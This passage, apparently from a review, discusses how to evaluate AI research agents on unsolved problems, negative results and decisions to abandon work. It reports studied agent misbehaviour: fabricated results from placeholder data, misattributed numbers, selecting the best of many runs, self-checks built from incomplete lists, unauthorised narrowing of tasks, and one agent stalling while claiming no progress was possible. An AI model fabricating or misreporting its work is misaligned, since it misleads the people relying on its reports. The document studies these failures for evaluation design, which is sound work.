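Two measures of behaviour are also hard to interpret. The average research project lasted 67.0 ticks with the two mechanisms and 55.5 without them, but a rule that requires 60 ticks of commitment would lengthen projects whether or not the extra time was useful. After 71.7% of the periodic reviews, the agent deepened or checked its existing work, but the supervisor was refusing most changes of direction at the time, so the reviews may not have been the cause.

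Longer runs added little, with Station recovering 61.2% of the findings after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300. Continuing is worthwhile only if the direction is good, and many were not. An author of the paper on planning rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The supervisor had instructions to approve most proposals and then enforce them, so agents could spend 60 ticks on an idea that an expert would have rejected at the start.

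In one of Du and Chung's examples, an agent responded more usefully to an unpromising direction. It had developed a working method for analysing how the game-playing program tracks fixed walls, but this tracking had little to do with planning. After this came up in a periodic review, the agent applied the same method to the boxes that the program has to push.

All three questions came from papers that had found something, so the experiments included no question that an agent should have abandoned.

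## Can research ability be tested on problems with no known solution?

A test built on unsolved problems would include dead ends, as ordinary research does. But its designers would have no answer to compare the agent's work with, so they would need another way to judge success. In the shadow evaluations, experts read and judged each finished paper, which is slow and depends on the reviewer. Other designers have tried conditions that experts write in advance, and proofs that a computer can check. Drawing problems at random shows how often attempts fail, but it doesn't settle what counts as success.

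### Conditions that experts write in advance

Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the 15 unpublished follow-ups in *Into the Unknown*. Lee and colleagues asked them for follow-ups that would be worth publishing if done well, and for a description of what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the drafts.

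One follow-up concerns SNAP, a method for predicting the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. SNAP describes each atom's surroundings with hand-designed numbers, and the agent has to replace these with a description learned from data. For the highest rating, the new method must match SNAP's accuracy on the more complex tantalum data with at most half the training data. It must also need substantially less training data for three other metals.

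Each task has two rubrics, and the agent receives all their conditions before it starts. The direction-specific rubric splits the scientist's demands into separate questions about the agent's paper, code and logs. The integrity rubric contains questions about whether the work is honest, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. GPT-6 Astra answers each question four times, and a submission passes a question if at least three answers give it the highest rating.

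The questions form three gates, and a submission must pass every question in all three. Nine agents attempted the 15 problems. They had web access, no time limit, and computing power chosen in consultation with the scientists. If an agent stopped before its submission was complete, a program could relaunch it up to five times. The table shows how many of the 135 submissions passed each gate, and how many would have passed if passing 90% of the questions had been enough.

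| Gate | What it asks | Passed every question | Passed at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is the work honest? | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | Does it include everything the task required? | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | Does it meet the scientist's conditions for success? | 0 | 12 |

Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate versions of the required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, so the overall score would have been near zero even if the science had been excellent. The scientific targets were missed by 83 submissions. At least 31 of the other 52 failed the integrity gate, so their reported success may not be real.

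The strict rule also makes a perfect result very unlikely. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed 83.6% of the direction-specific questions. If a rubric had 30 such questions (an illustrative number) and the results were independent, an agent with that pass rate would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time. An agent that passed 98% of the questions would still miss at least one almost half the time. A strict score can therefore stay at zero while agents improve a lot.

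The grader is harder to check than one in an ordinary benchmark, because there is no reference solution to run through it. Lee and colleagues asked each of the original scientists to criticize three anonymous AI-written papers. The grader's judgments matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. On broader scientific quality, the rubrics covered about 75% of the criticisms, and the grader's judgments matched 64% of those. This shows that the grader can find faults that experts find, but not that it would pass a paper that experts would accept.

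### Was it wrong to stop?

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out why agents fell short. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished. In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission.

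"Insufficient backtracking", which appeared in 34 runs, is the finding most relevant to feasibility. In these runs, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall or went ahead with a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. On the SNAP task, GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve its method, but it still missed the target for saving data and did worse than SNAP on all three other metals. The agent acknowledged these shortfalls and went on to write the paper.

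This could be a failure of persistence or a reasonable decision to abandon the goal. Nobody has shown that a learned description can match SNAP with half the data. Other tasks require a fivefold reduction in computation, or an advantage on four out of five test functions. These thresholds are based on what the scientists would consider a strong result, not on results anyone has achieved. Some scientists allowed for doubt when they edited the tasks. On the task with the fivefold target, the scientist added partial credit for twofold and threefold reductions. On a task about simulating plasma, the scientist warned that it was unclear what physical effects the new terms could describe.

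Lee and colleagues reply that they object not to negative findings but to "the decision to stop pursuing a specified objective". This is a good reply in some cases. The scientist had assigned the objective, the agent had no deadline, and some unmet requirements, such as a missing log, could plainly be met. If the agent loses nothing by taking more time, the stopping rule from the model of research projects also favours continuing as long as there is any chance of success.

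But this standard measures whether the agent followed its instructions, even if the objective was unreachable. An agent that correctly recognizes a dead end gets the same label as one that gives up too soon. Following instructions is worth measuring, but it is different from research judgement. Extra time also costs money, since the SNAP task runs on eight high-end graphics processors. The count of 34 is therefore good evidence that agents stop short of assigned goals, but weaker evidence that they stop when they should continue.

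Existing data could separate some of these cases. Nine agents attempted each problem, so if one of them honestly met a requirement, the others could have met it too. This would not prove that anyone can meet all the requirements at once, because they may conflict. A requirement that no agent has met could still be either impossible or just too hard for these agents.

Run length doesn't resolve the question either. When Lee and colleagues compared each agent's runs on different problems, longer runs passed about as many questions as shorter ones. But the agents chose when to stop and may have worked longer on harder problems. To find out whether persistence helps, researchers have to make agents continue on problems known to have solutions.

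### Proofs that a computer can check

Research ability can be tested on unsolved problems in mathematics, because checking a proof doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Researchers can write a problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program then checks every step of a proposed proof. Some answers are even easier to check. A number is called powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 and 9. Nobody knows whether three consecutive powerful numbers exist, but anyone could verify an example by factoring the three numbers.

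Epoch AI, a research organization, uses this approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The original FrontierMath questions had known answers, but these newer problems are unsolved. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Epoch accepts only machine-checked answers to them. The paper's own benchmark contains 200 research problems in mathematics, of which 110 were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, and 90 are still open. Four of the solved problems come from Epoch's September 2026 release on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the four asks how large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}.

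Yao and colleagues tested seven agents on 50 of the problems, 40 solved and 10 open. The problem files did not indicate which were open. In the main condition, the agents had no web access and three hours per problem, and two independent programs had to accept a proof. The agents could stop at any time. In a second set of runs, a program resumed agents that had stopped and sent them the time left and concrete suggestions for work to try. The table shows the results on the 40 solved problems.

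| Model | Median minutes before stopping | Solved when free to stop | Solved when resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 0 | 0 |

The three agents that stopped earliest gained the most from continuing. Each agent had only one attempt per problem, so some of the differences may be luck, but the pattern suggests that these three gave up on problems they could have solved. The extra solutions took a lot of time. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 50 resumed attempts, 40 ran to the three-hour limit, adding up to 120 hours of work for five more solutions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a solution, as in the stopping model.

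In 41 of its 50 resumed attempts without web access, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went round after round without using its tools. Most of its attempts stalled while it repeated that no progress was possible. The agent may have recognized a famous open problem and assumed that it was out of reach. That assumption would be the opposite of a feasibility guarantee, and it would often be wrong here, because 40 of the 50 problems had solutions. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could do so by telling some agents that a problem has been solved.

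A problem may have a solution that takes more than three hours to find. The 40 problems include a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a prize in 2000, and failing to solve it in three hours doesn't show that an agent is weak. Agents succeeded mostly on easier problems. Of the 53 accepted solutions from all runs without access to the current web, 44 were for three less important problems that people had solved with short constructions.

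Recently solved problems also bring back the risk of contamination. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and a later model from the same developer might have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that leave out such problems, along with any solved before the model's training ended. These exclusions change GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 7 of 40 to 4 of 15. With access to the current web, agents solved up to 27 of the 40, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the agent had fetched a page with the published solution.

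Machine checking also depends on whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant. A valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't solve the original problem, and AI agents reviewed the translations. For a solved problem, a proof that contradicts the known answer can expose a mistake, but an open problem has no known answer to check against. If the checkers ever accept a proof for an open problem, Yao and colleagues think an error in the statement is the more likely explanation, and they would review the statement before claiming a discovery.

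### Conjectures drawn at random

Companies that announce AI solutions to famous problems rarely say how many other problems their systems failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't calculate the base rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would suggest a much better chance of success on the next attempt than ten from 2,000.

Researchers can estimate this figure by random sampling because they choose the problems before anyone knows how the attempts will turn out, so failures appear in the sample about as often as they would across the whole collection. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) applied this method to mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. They drew 200 papers at random from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from recent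 preprints, and took one conjecture from each.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture first, and could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". It was told that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left. Both had the notes from earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Share with a proposed answer |
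|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| All three | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% |

The share of conjectures answered fell with each attempt even though the models got stronger, probably because the easier ones had already been answered. The median cost per conjecture was under $2 at every stage. With 200 conjectures, the margin of error on the overall share is about ±7 percentage points.

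That margin covers only sampling error. A much larger uncertainty is how many of the 125 answers are correct, because no experts checked them. Each answer got a review from a fresh copy of the model that produced it, and 84% passed. A copy may overlook the same mistakes as the original, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems. Some of the answers were also not new, since nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that later preprints had already settled.

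The conjectures in the sample may also be easier than other open problems. Authors sometimes include a conjecture that nobody has seriously tried to prove, and they may expect someone to settle it soon. A high success rate on these conjectures is compatible with a low one on OpenFrontiers, where experts had failed for decades to solve many of the problems and each proof had to pass two checking programs.

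Another advantage of random sampling is that nobody filters out the false conjectures. More of the proposed answers were counterexamples than proofs. An agent that assumed every conjecture was true, as many models did with the altered competition problems in BrokenMath, would have missed most of these answers.

### Counterexamples to what the authors wrote

Some of those counterexamples refute a conjecture only as it was worded. For example, one might claim that in any group of people, two have the same number of friends within the group. This is true if friendship is mutual and the group has at least two people. A group of one person is a counterexample to the claim as worded, but it doesn't refute the idea behind it.

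Jenne and colleagues found answers of this kind. One refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another used a graph with a single point, which the model called a "literal counterexample". In several cases, the model also suggested a small change to the wording that would rule out its own example.

Authors write for specialists and leave out conditions that every specialist would assume, or state them many pages earlier. The smallest cases are also among the easiest to try. Jenne and colleagues had told the models to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but this did not prevent the problem. The later models may have had more trouble because they saw only the conjecture and an extract of relevant definitions, and AI reviewers often judged such extracts incomplete.

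According to the AI reviewers, many of the first two models' counterexamples exploited imprecise wording. The reviewers classed about 60% of these models' counterexamples as ones a specialist would routinely try. GPT-6 Astra Pro's counterexamples were more substantial, and five of the six required a less obvious construction. Trivial counterexamples can still help authors correct a statement, but a benchmark that counted them as solved problems would overstate research ability.

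### Why machine learning is harder to test this way

Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 records from lists of open problems. Of these, 93% concern mathematics and only 70 concern machine learning. This imbalance partly reflects the lists they searched, but machine learning questions are also harder to state in a way that lets a computer recognize an answer.

Success is easier to verify than failure. Designers could set a target that nobody has reached, such as a micro-F1 of 90 on the tokenization task, and run the agent's tokenizer on hidden test data. They would need several training runs to rule out luck, which checking a proof doesn't require, but they would not need a reference solution.

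Failure is harder to judge than success. An agent that suspects a mathematical conjecture is false can try to refute it with a single counterexample. But to show that no tokenizer reaches 90, an agent would have to rule out every possible tokenizer. Testing a thousand would not be enough, because the next might work, and some of the thousand may have failed only because of bugs or poor settings. The agent in the TabPFN shadow evaluation made the mistake of generalizing from six signals to all of them.

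In mathematics too, an agent that finds neither a proof nor a counterexample has learned almost nothing about whether a conjecture is true. But a conjecture can often be proved or disproved in a way that others can check. In machine learning, an agent can sometimes prove that a task contradicts itself or that the data lack the necessary information, but most disappointing projects end without such a proof. Graders then have to judge how much credit a well-supported negative finding deserves.

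### What a score of zero means

An agent's success rate on a set of problems, $r$, depends on the share of problems that are feasible, $f$, and on the agent's success rate on those, $a$:

$$r = f \times a$$

An agent's score is the fraction of tasks that are feasible, $f$, multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. When designers have verified that every task is feasible, $f$ is 1, so a low score means that the agent rarely succeeds on feasible tasks. On unsolved problems, $f$ is unknown, so a low score could also mean that few of the problems are feasible. An agent that solves 20% of problems when all are feasible gets the same score as one that solves every feasible problem when only 20% are.

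Small sets make this worse. If an agent fails all $n$ problems, its true success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the usual 95% confidence level. The table gives this upper bound for an agent that scores zero on each of the sets above.

| Set of problems | Highest plausible success rate | What could explain a zero |
|---|---|---|
| 40 solved problems in OpenFrontiers | 7% | The agent is weak, or three hours are too few |
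| 10 open problems in OpenFrontiers | 26% | The same, or no proof is within reach |
| 15 follow-ups in *Into the Unknown* | 18% | The agent is weak, the conditions are unreachable, or the grader rejects good work |
| 200 conjectures in OpenConjecture | 1.5% | The agent is weak, or typical new conjectures are too hard |

The ambiguity matters less for the random sample, because the sample directly estimates $r$, which is all someone needs to predict what will happen when an agent tries a typical new conjecture. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the agent is a good researcher.

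Designers can reduce the ambiguity by testing the conditions that any competent agent could meet separately from those that may be out of reach. The integrity gate covers the first kind, so failing it is more informative about an agent than failing the sufficiency gate.

Mixing solved and unsolved problems also helps, as long as there are enough of each. In the resumed runs without web access, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 7 of the 40 problems with known solutions (17.5%) and none of the 10 open ones. If the open problems were no harder than the others, an agent with that success rate would fail all ten about 15% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the open problems are harder. With 40 open problems, the chance of failing them all would be less than 0.1%.

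## How can an evaluation give credit for a negative result?

Many benchmarks for machine learning research reward only improvements on a baseline's score. *FML-bench* (2026), for example, has 18 tasks in which the agent must improve an established method. If the score is the size of the improvement, an agent that shows convincingly that an idea doesn't work gets zero, the same as an agent that returns the baseline unchanged.

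An agent's log in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes work that a score based only on improvement would ignore. The agent was training a language model to follow instructions more precisely. Before training, the model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. A later version seemed to reach 0.52, but on only 50 prompts, with a standard error of 0.07. The agent then ran the full test, found that none of its trained versions beat the original model, and concluded that the training recipe was at fault. That finding could save another researcher from repeating the 15 experiments, but the improvement is zero. If the agent had kept to the 50 prompts, it could have reported a gain of almost five points.

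Luck can also raise an improvement score. If a method's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 points above the method's mean. An agent can therefore appear to improve a baseline by running it ten times and keeping the best result, unless the designers retrain the submitted method themselves. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study called InnovationEval in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

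### Invented results

An agent whose experiment fails may also make up a result. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended research topics from conference workshops and had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments on ten of them. According to the benchmark's AI judge, eight of the ten sets of results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the paper's headline figure of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. Human annotators separately checked ten complete papers from each of two agent systems and confirmed faked results in more than half of each system's papers.

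From the logs, this seems to have happened because the agent often made up plausible numbers and carried on when the code crashed or a software package was missing, even when its instructions forbade fabrication.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on 33 scenarios in which nobody could honestly complete the task. In one, the data file has column headings but no data. The agent could quit and explain the problem. Human annotators found outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or unsound work in 34.2%. Removing the pressure to finish from the prompt reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still generated synthetic data just as often, but they disclosed it more often.

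Invented numbers may now be a smaller problem than misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers in 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A score from the wrong run can make a good method look useless, so this error can spoil a negative result as easily as a positive one. A check that only searched the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so a grader has to trace each number to the run that produced it.

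### What a sound negative result contains

An honest report of a failed experiment can still be poor evidence. To deserve credit for a negative result, an agent should state its claim before it sees the outcome. "SAGE does not raise micro-F1 by 1 point or more over WordPiece on these seven tasks" is specific enough to test. A claim chosen afterwards can fit whatever happened. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent for analysing product experiments sometimes recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings. An agent could similarly produce a negative result by dropping the favourable days. The agent should also report every experiment that bears on the claim. One test in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) checks this by asking the agent to report one of its 12 experiments and suppress the rest.

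Next, the agent has to show that the experiment worked. Many of Weng and colleagues' failed tests ended early because of coding errors, and even code that runs may not test the idea. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of agents with and without a certain tool. In one candidate task, the agent ran for 41 turns and never used the tool. Both groups were in effect treated the same, so the task could not show whether the tool helped.

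To meet this requirement, the agent needs to check that the new component was active and run a positive control, which is the same procedure applied to a case where an effect is known to exist. Oh and colleagues had something close to a positive control for their negative finding on SAGE, because their experiments detected a gain from MATTER. If they had found no gain from any tokenizer, the fault might have been in their training code or their tests.

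The experiment also needs enough statistical power to detect an effect of the claimed size. Finally, the conclusion should cover only what the experiment tested, which was not the case in the TabPFN agent's paper.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that an agent compares a new method with a baseline by training each one $n$ times, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the agent needs approximately

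$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each method. This is a normal approximation, which treats the difference between the two averages as normally distributed and $\sigma$ as known. With $\sigma = 1$ point, five runs of each method can detect a gain of about 1.8 points with 80% power, while detecting 1 point takes 16 runs of each.

| Runs of each method | Gain detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 1-point gain |
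|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 35% |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 61% |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 81% |
| 63 | 0.5 points | Nearly 100% |

The approximation is slightly optimistic for small samples because the agent has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. With a t-test, which allows for this, five runs of each method can detect a gain of about 2.0 points, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 17 runs of each method instead of 16.

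An agent that makes five runs of each method will therefore miss a true 1-point gain about two-thirds of the time. Its report should include a confidence interval to show which differences the experiment has ruled out. If the two averages are equal after five runs each, the 95% interval is ±1.2 points, so a 1-point gain is still possible. If they are equal after 16 runs each, the interval is only ±0.7 points, and the agent can reasonably claim that the method doesn't add a full point.

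Many evaluations are noisier than this example. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports standard deviations above 1.5 points between repeated runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point gain would take 36 runs of each method. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also finds that ranking combinations of coding agents and models takes tens of runs.

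A benchmark's budget has to allow for these runs. On FML-bench, one validation run takes up to 40 minutes, so 32 runs could take 21 hours, longer than the 12 hours that ResearchGym gives an agent for a whole task. Agents can sometimes use fewer runs by training both methods with the same random seeds and comparing their scores in pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, eight pairs are enough to detect a 1-point gain.

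### Tasks with a planted null

Designers can test whether agents reach sound negative conclusions by giving them a planted null, which is data that contain no effect. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, simulated 350 series of monthly investment returns, each with eight candidate predictors. Nothing predicted the returns in 110 of the series, while one predictor explained 0.25% to 1% of the variation in the other 240. The agents had to build a forecasting model and judge whether it would beat the average of past returns as a forecast. Their instructions allowed them to conclude that no model would.

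Liu then repeated part of the experiment, instructing the agents to claim an improvement only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had tried. The table compares the results without and with this instruction to those of a conventional regression test. The detection rates are for the strongest signal, which explains 1% of the variation.

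The last column, which is not from Liu's paper, gives the probability that a series has no signal when the analyst doesn't claim an improvement, assuming that half of all series have the 1% signal. If $\alpha$ is the rate of false claims and $\pi$ is the detection rate, this probability is $(1-\alpha)/[(1-\alpha)+(1-\pi)]$.

| Analyst | False claims on null data | Real signals detected | Chance that "no improvement" means no signal |
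|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 72% → 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 66% → 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 67% → 54% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | 68% |

The rule nearly eliminated false claims, but it also made the agents' negative verdicts less informative. Sol made no mistakes on the null data, yet its verdict of "no improvement" raises the probability of no signal only from 50% to 52%. Sol's caution could still be reasonable, since it may have had too little evidence to claim an improvement, but that is different from having evidence that there was none. A reporting form should therefore let agents choose between "no effect of this size" and "inconclusive", and a grader should credit only the first as a negative result.

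A planted null, meaning a task built to contain no improvement, still has a reference solution. The designers know that the right answer is "nothing here", so they can grade it with as much certainty as an ordinary benchmark task, but the agent can no longer assume there is an improvement to find. Designers have to mix the nulls with matched tasks that look the same but contain a planted effect. Otherwise, agents could learn that the answer is always "no".

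Liu also tested the effect of telling agents what to expect. On the same data, Opus claimed an improvement in 32% of cases when told that success was very unlikely and in 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. Sol's rate rose from 19% to 59%. This is close to a direct test of the information effect, but it measures claims of success rather than actual success. The encouraging statement also increased false claims on data with no signal.

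### Nulls made from real data

Simulated data are easy to control but may not resemble the data that researchers use. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, instead shuffled each column of a real dataset independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. For each of 11 datasets, they ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on the original version and 100 times on the shuffled one. Each time, it answered a yes-or-no research question on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").

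They report that a "yes" was not well supported for six of the datasets. For five of these, the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side. On the sixth, it leaned towards "yes" with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data. These results are therefore better evidence that single runs are unreliable than that the agent usually finds patterns in noise.

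Designers can also use data from a period when an effect could not have existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. An analysis that finds many AI-written reviews among them must be wrong.

A null task is harder when a tempting mistake can produce a false effect. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) uses medical data in which a harmless exposure can look harmful if the statistical adjustments are poorly chosen. Claude, Gemini and GLM reported harm more often when the prompt called the exposure alcohol than when it called it a vaccine, by 24, 44 and 56 percentage points respectively. In a matched version where the harm was real, Claude's gap was 84 points, so it reported the harm in at most 16% of the vaccine runs. An agent that answers "no effect"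 because it expects none may be right on the null task, but it will miss the effect in the version with real harm.

These examples all involve data analysis. For machine learning experiments, designers could offer two training methods under different names, run the training themselves and return only the scores. In the null version, the two methods would be identical. In the matched version, one would have a known advantage of, say, 1 point. The agent would have to decide how many runs to request and what to conclude. Hiding the code would prevent the agent from reading the answer there, but the task could then no longer test whether the agent can implement a method correctly.

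### Claims that do not replicate

Published claims that failed to replicate are another source of negative results. In most replication benchmarks, the published result is the target. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that an agent would therefore fail if it found a real error in a paper and got a different, correct result. Abram also notes that asking an agent to find the error in a paper guarantees that there is one, while asking it to review the paper leaves it to judge whether there is anything to find.

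If a benchmark includes both sound and unsound claims, a positive result is no longer guaranteed. According to *ReplicatorBench* (2026), an existing benchmark called REPRO-Bench gives agents the original code and data for 112 social science papers that vary in reproducibility. ReplicatorBench also covers the social and behavioural sciences, but it concerns replication with new data, where a statistical criterion set in advance determines whether the claim holds. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes P-Bench, which applies similar scoring to single analyses. An agent decides whether to reject a hypothesis, and the grader compares its decision with that of a reference analysis, so concluding that there is too little evidence to reject can be the correct answer.

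The labels in such sets are less certain than those of planted nulls, because a true claim can fail to replicate by chance. If half of the claims in a set are true, and each replication had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 17% of the claims that failed to replicate would be true. An agent that correctly supported one of them would lose marks. Well-known replication failures may also be in the models' training data.

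### A negative result that passed peer review

Peer reviewers can give credit for a negative result without an answer key. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at the ICLR conference, with the organizers' permission. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

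The paper tested a method for training neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, such as solving new arithmetic expressions made of known numbers and operations. The method penalized large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

This negative result has serious weaknesses as evidence, although the system wrote down its hypothesis in advance. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network can answer repeated examples from memory, which could hide a real difference in how well it handles new ones. The penalty applied to the network's input representations, but one reviewer's summary says it applied to the hidden states, which the network computes as it reads. That reviewer therefore gave credit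 for a test of a different method. Reviewers also noted that the experiments covered only one type of network, too few to support a general conclusion.

The acceptance shows that an agent system can produce a negative-results paper that reviewers find worth discussing, and that a venue can reward such work. It does not show that the finding is correct or that the system can produce such papers reliably. People selected three of about 40 ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best paper from each. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time.

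### Discouraging cheap negative results

Agents would exploit credit for negative results in a benchmark that accepted any report of failure, because it is easier to fail than to succeed. They would also exploit it in a benchmark made up entirely of planted nulls, where an agent could get full marks by always answering "no effect".

Matched tasks remove this shortcut if the agent must get both members of a pair right to earn credit, because an agent that always says "no effect" then scores zero. If Liu had scored Sol on such pairs, and Sol's answers within each pair were independent, Sol would have scored 47% without the 5% rule and only 6% with it, despite its perfect record on the null data.

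Designers can apply the same principle to a single negative result by asking the agent to submit its analysis as a program. They would then run it on a version of the data with a planted effect of the size the agent claims to have ruled out. If the program missed the effect, the negative result would get no credit, so an agent could not pass by running a weak test or leaving a bug in its code. A sound negative result would also take a fair amount of compute. In the earlier example, two runs of each method are enough to detect a 2.8-point gain with 80% power, but an agent needs about 16 of each to argue that a 1-point gain is absent. Designers would still need a separate score for whether the agent stopped work at the right time.

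An agent could do careful work on a claim that nobody cares about. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper systematically favoured honest but narrow framings. In a fixed task, designers can prevent this by choosing the claim and the effect size themselves. In open-ended research, experts could rate the question and the planned experiment before anyone knows the result. They would need to judge how plausible the idea is and how useful a negative answer would be. Si and colleagues' reviewers often assumed instead that the idea would work.

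## How can an evaluation test the decision to abandon a line of work?

AARRI-Bench, the set of 82 short research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher*, includes one about recognizing a dead end. A team wants BERT-base, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences more accurately. The team has spent five rounds adjusting two training settings without success. The agent reads the log of each round and writes a report recommending either more tuning or a different approach. The designers consider it correct to stop tuning.

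The paper gives no separate score for the dead-end task. The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3% of all tasks. In the independent judgement category, which includes the dead-end task, five of the 16 combinations tied for first with 76.9% (10 of 13 tasks). Each of the five failed three tasks, and the dead-end task could have been one of them.

Even a pass would be weak evidence, because an agent that always recommends stopping would also pass. The benchmark has no matching task with similar logs where more tuning would work. In the closest counterpart, a model that combines photographs with radar images scores 41.2, well below the baseline's 55.8. The part of the network that handles radar is barely active, so the agent should look for faults before it gives up on the method. But the instructions already tell it to do this "instead of concluding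 that the method is simply bad", so the task doesn't test whether the agent would make that decision itself.

The grading can also fail correct answers, because the designers chose not to use an AI judge and their programs check for particular words instead. In another task, an agent correctly refused to falsify a result but failed because its reply lacked a phrase such as "cannot" or "will not". A sound recommendation to stop could fail in the same way.

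### Stopping a run, changing the approach and dropping the goal

The dead-end task tests backtracking rather than abandonment, because a team that stops tuning and tries something else still wants a more accurate classifier. An agent partway through a project can stop a run, change its approach or drop the goal, and designers need different information to grade each decision. The table uses the tokenization task as an example.

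| Decision | Example | What designers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | End a training run whose score is falling behind | Whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had let it finish |
| Change the approach | Replace hand-written text patterns with a trained detector | Whether another approach would do better with the remaining budget |
| Drop the goal | Report that WordPiece can't be beaten within the budget, and start another task | Whether any approach could still reach the goal, and what else the budget could achieve |

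Designers can check whether an agent was right to abandon a single run by letting the run finish. To grade a change of approach, they can use a reference solution, or restart copies of the agent from the same point with different approaches. Dropping the goal is the hardest decision to grade because whether it was right depends on every possible approach, including those nobody has tried.

An agent can be good at small corrections and bad at large ones, like the two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*.

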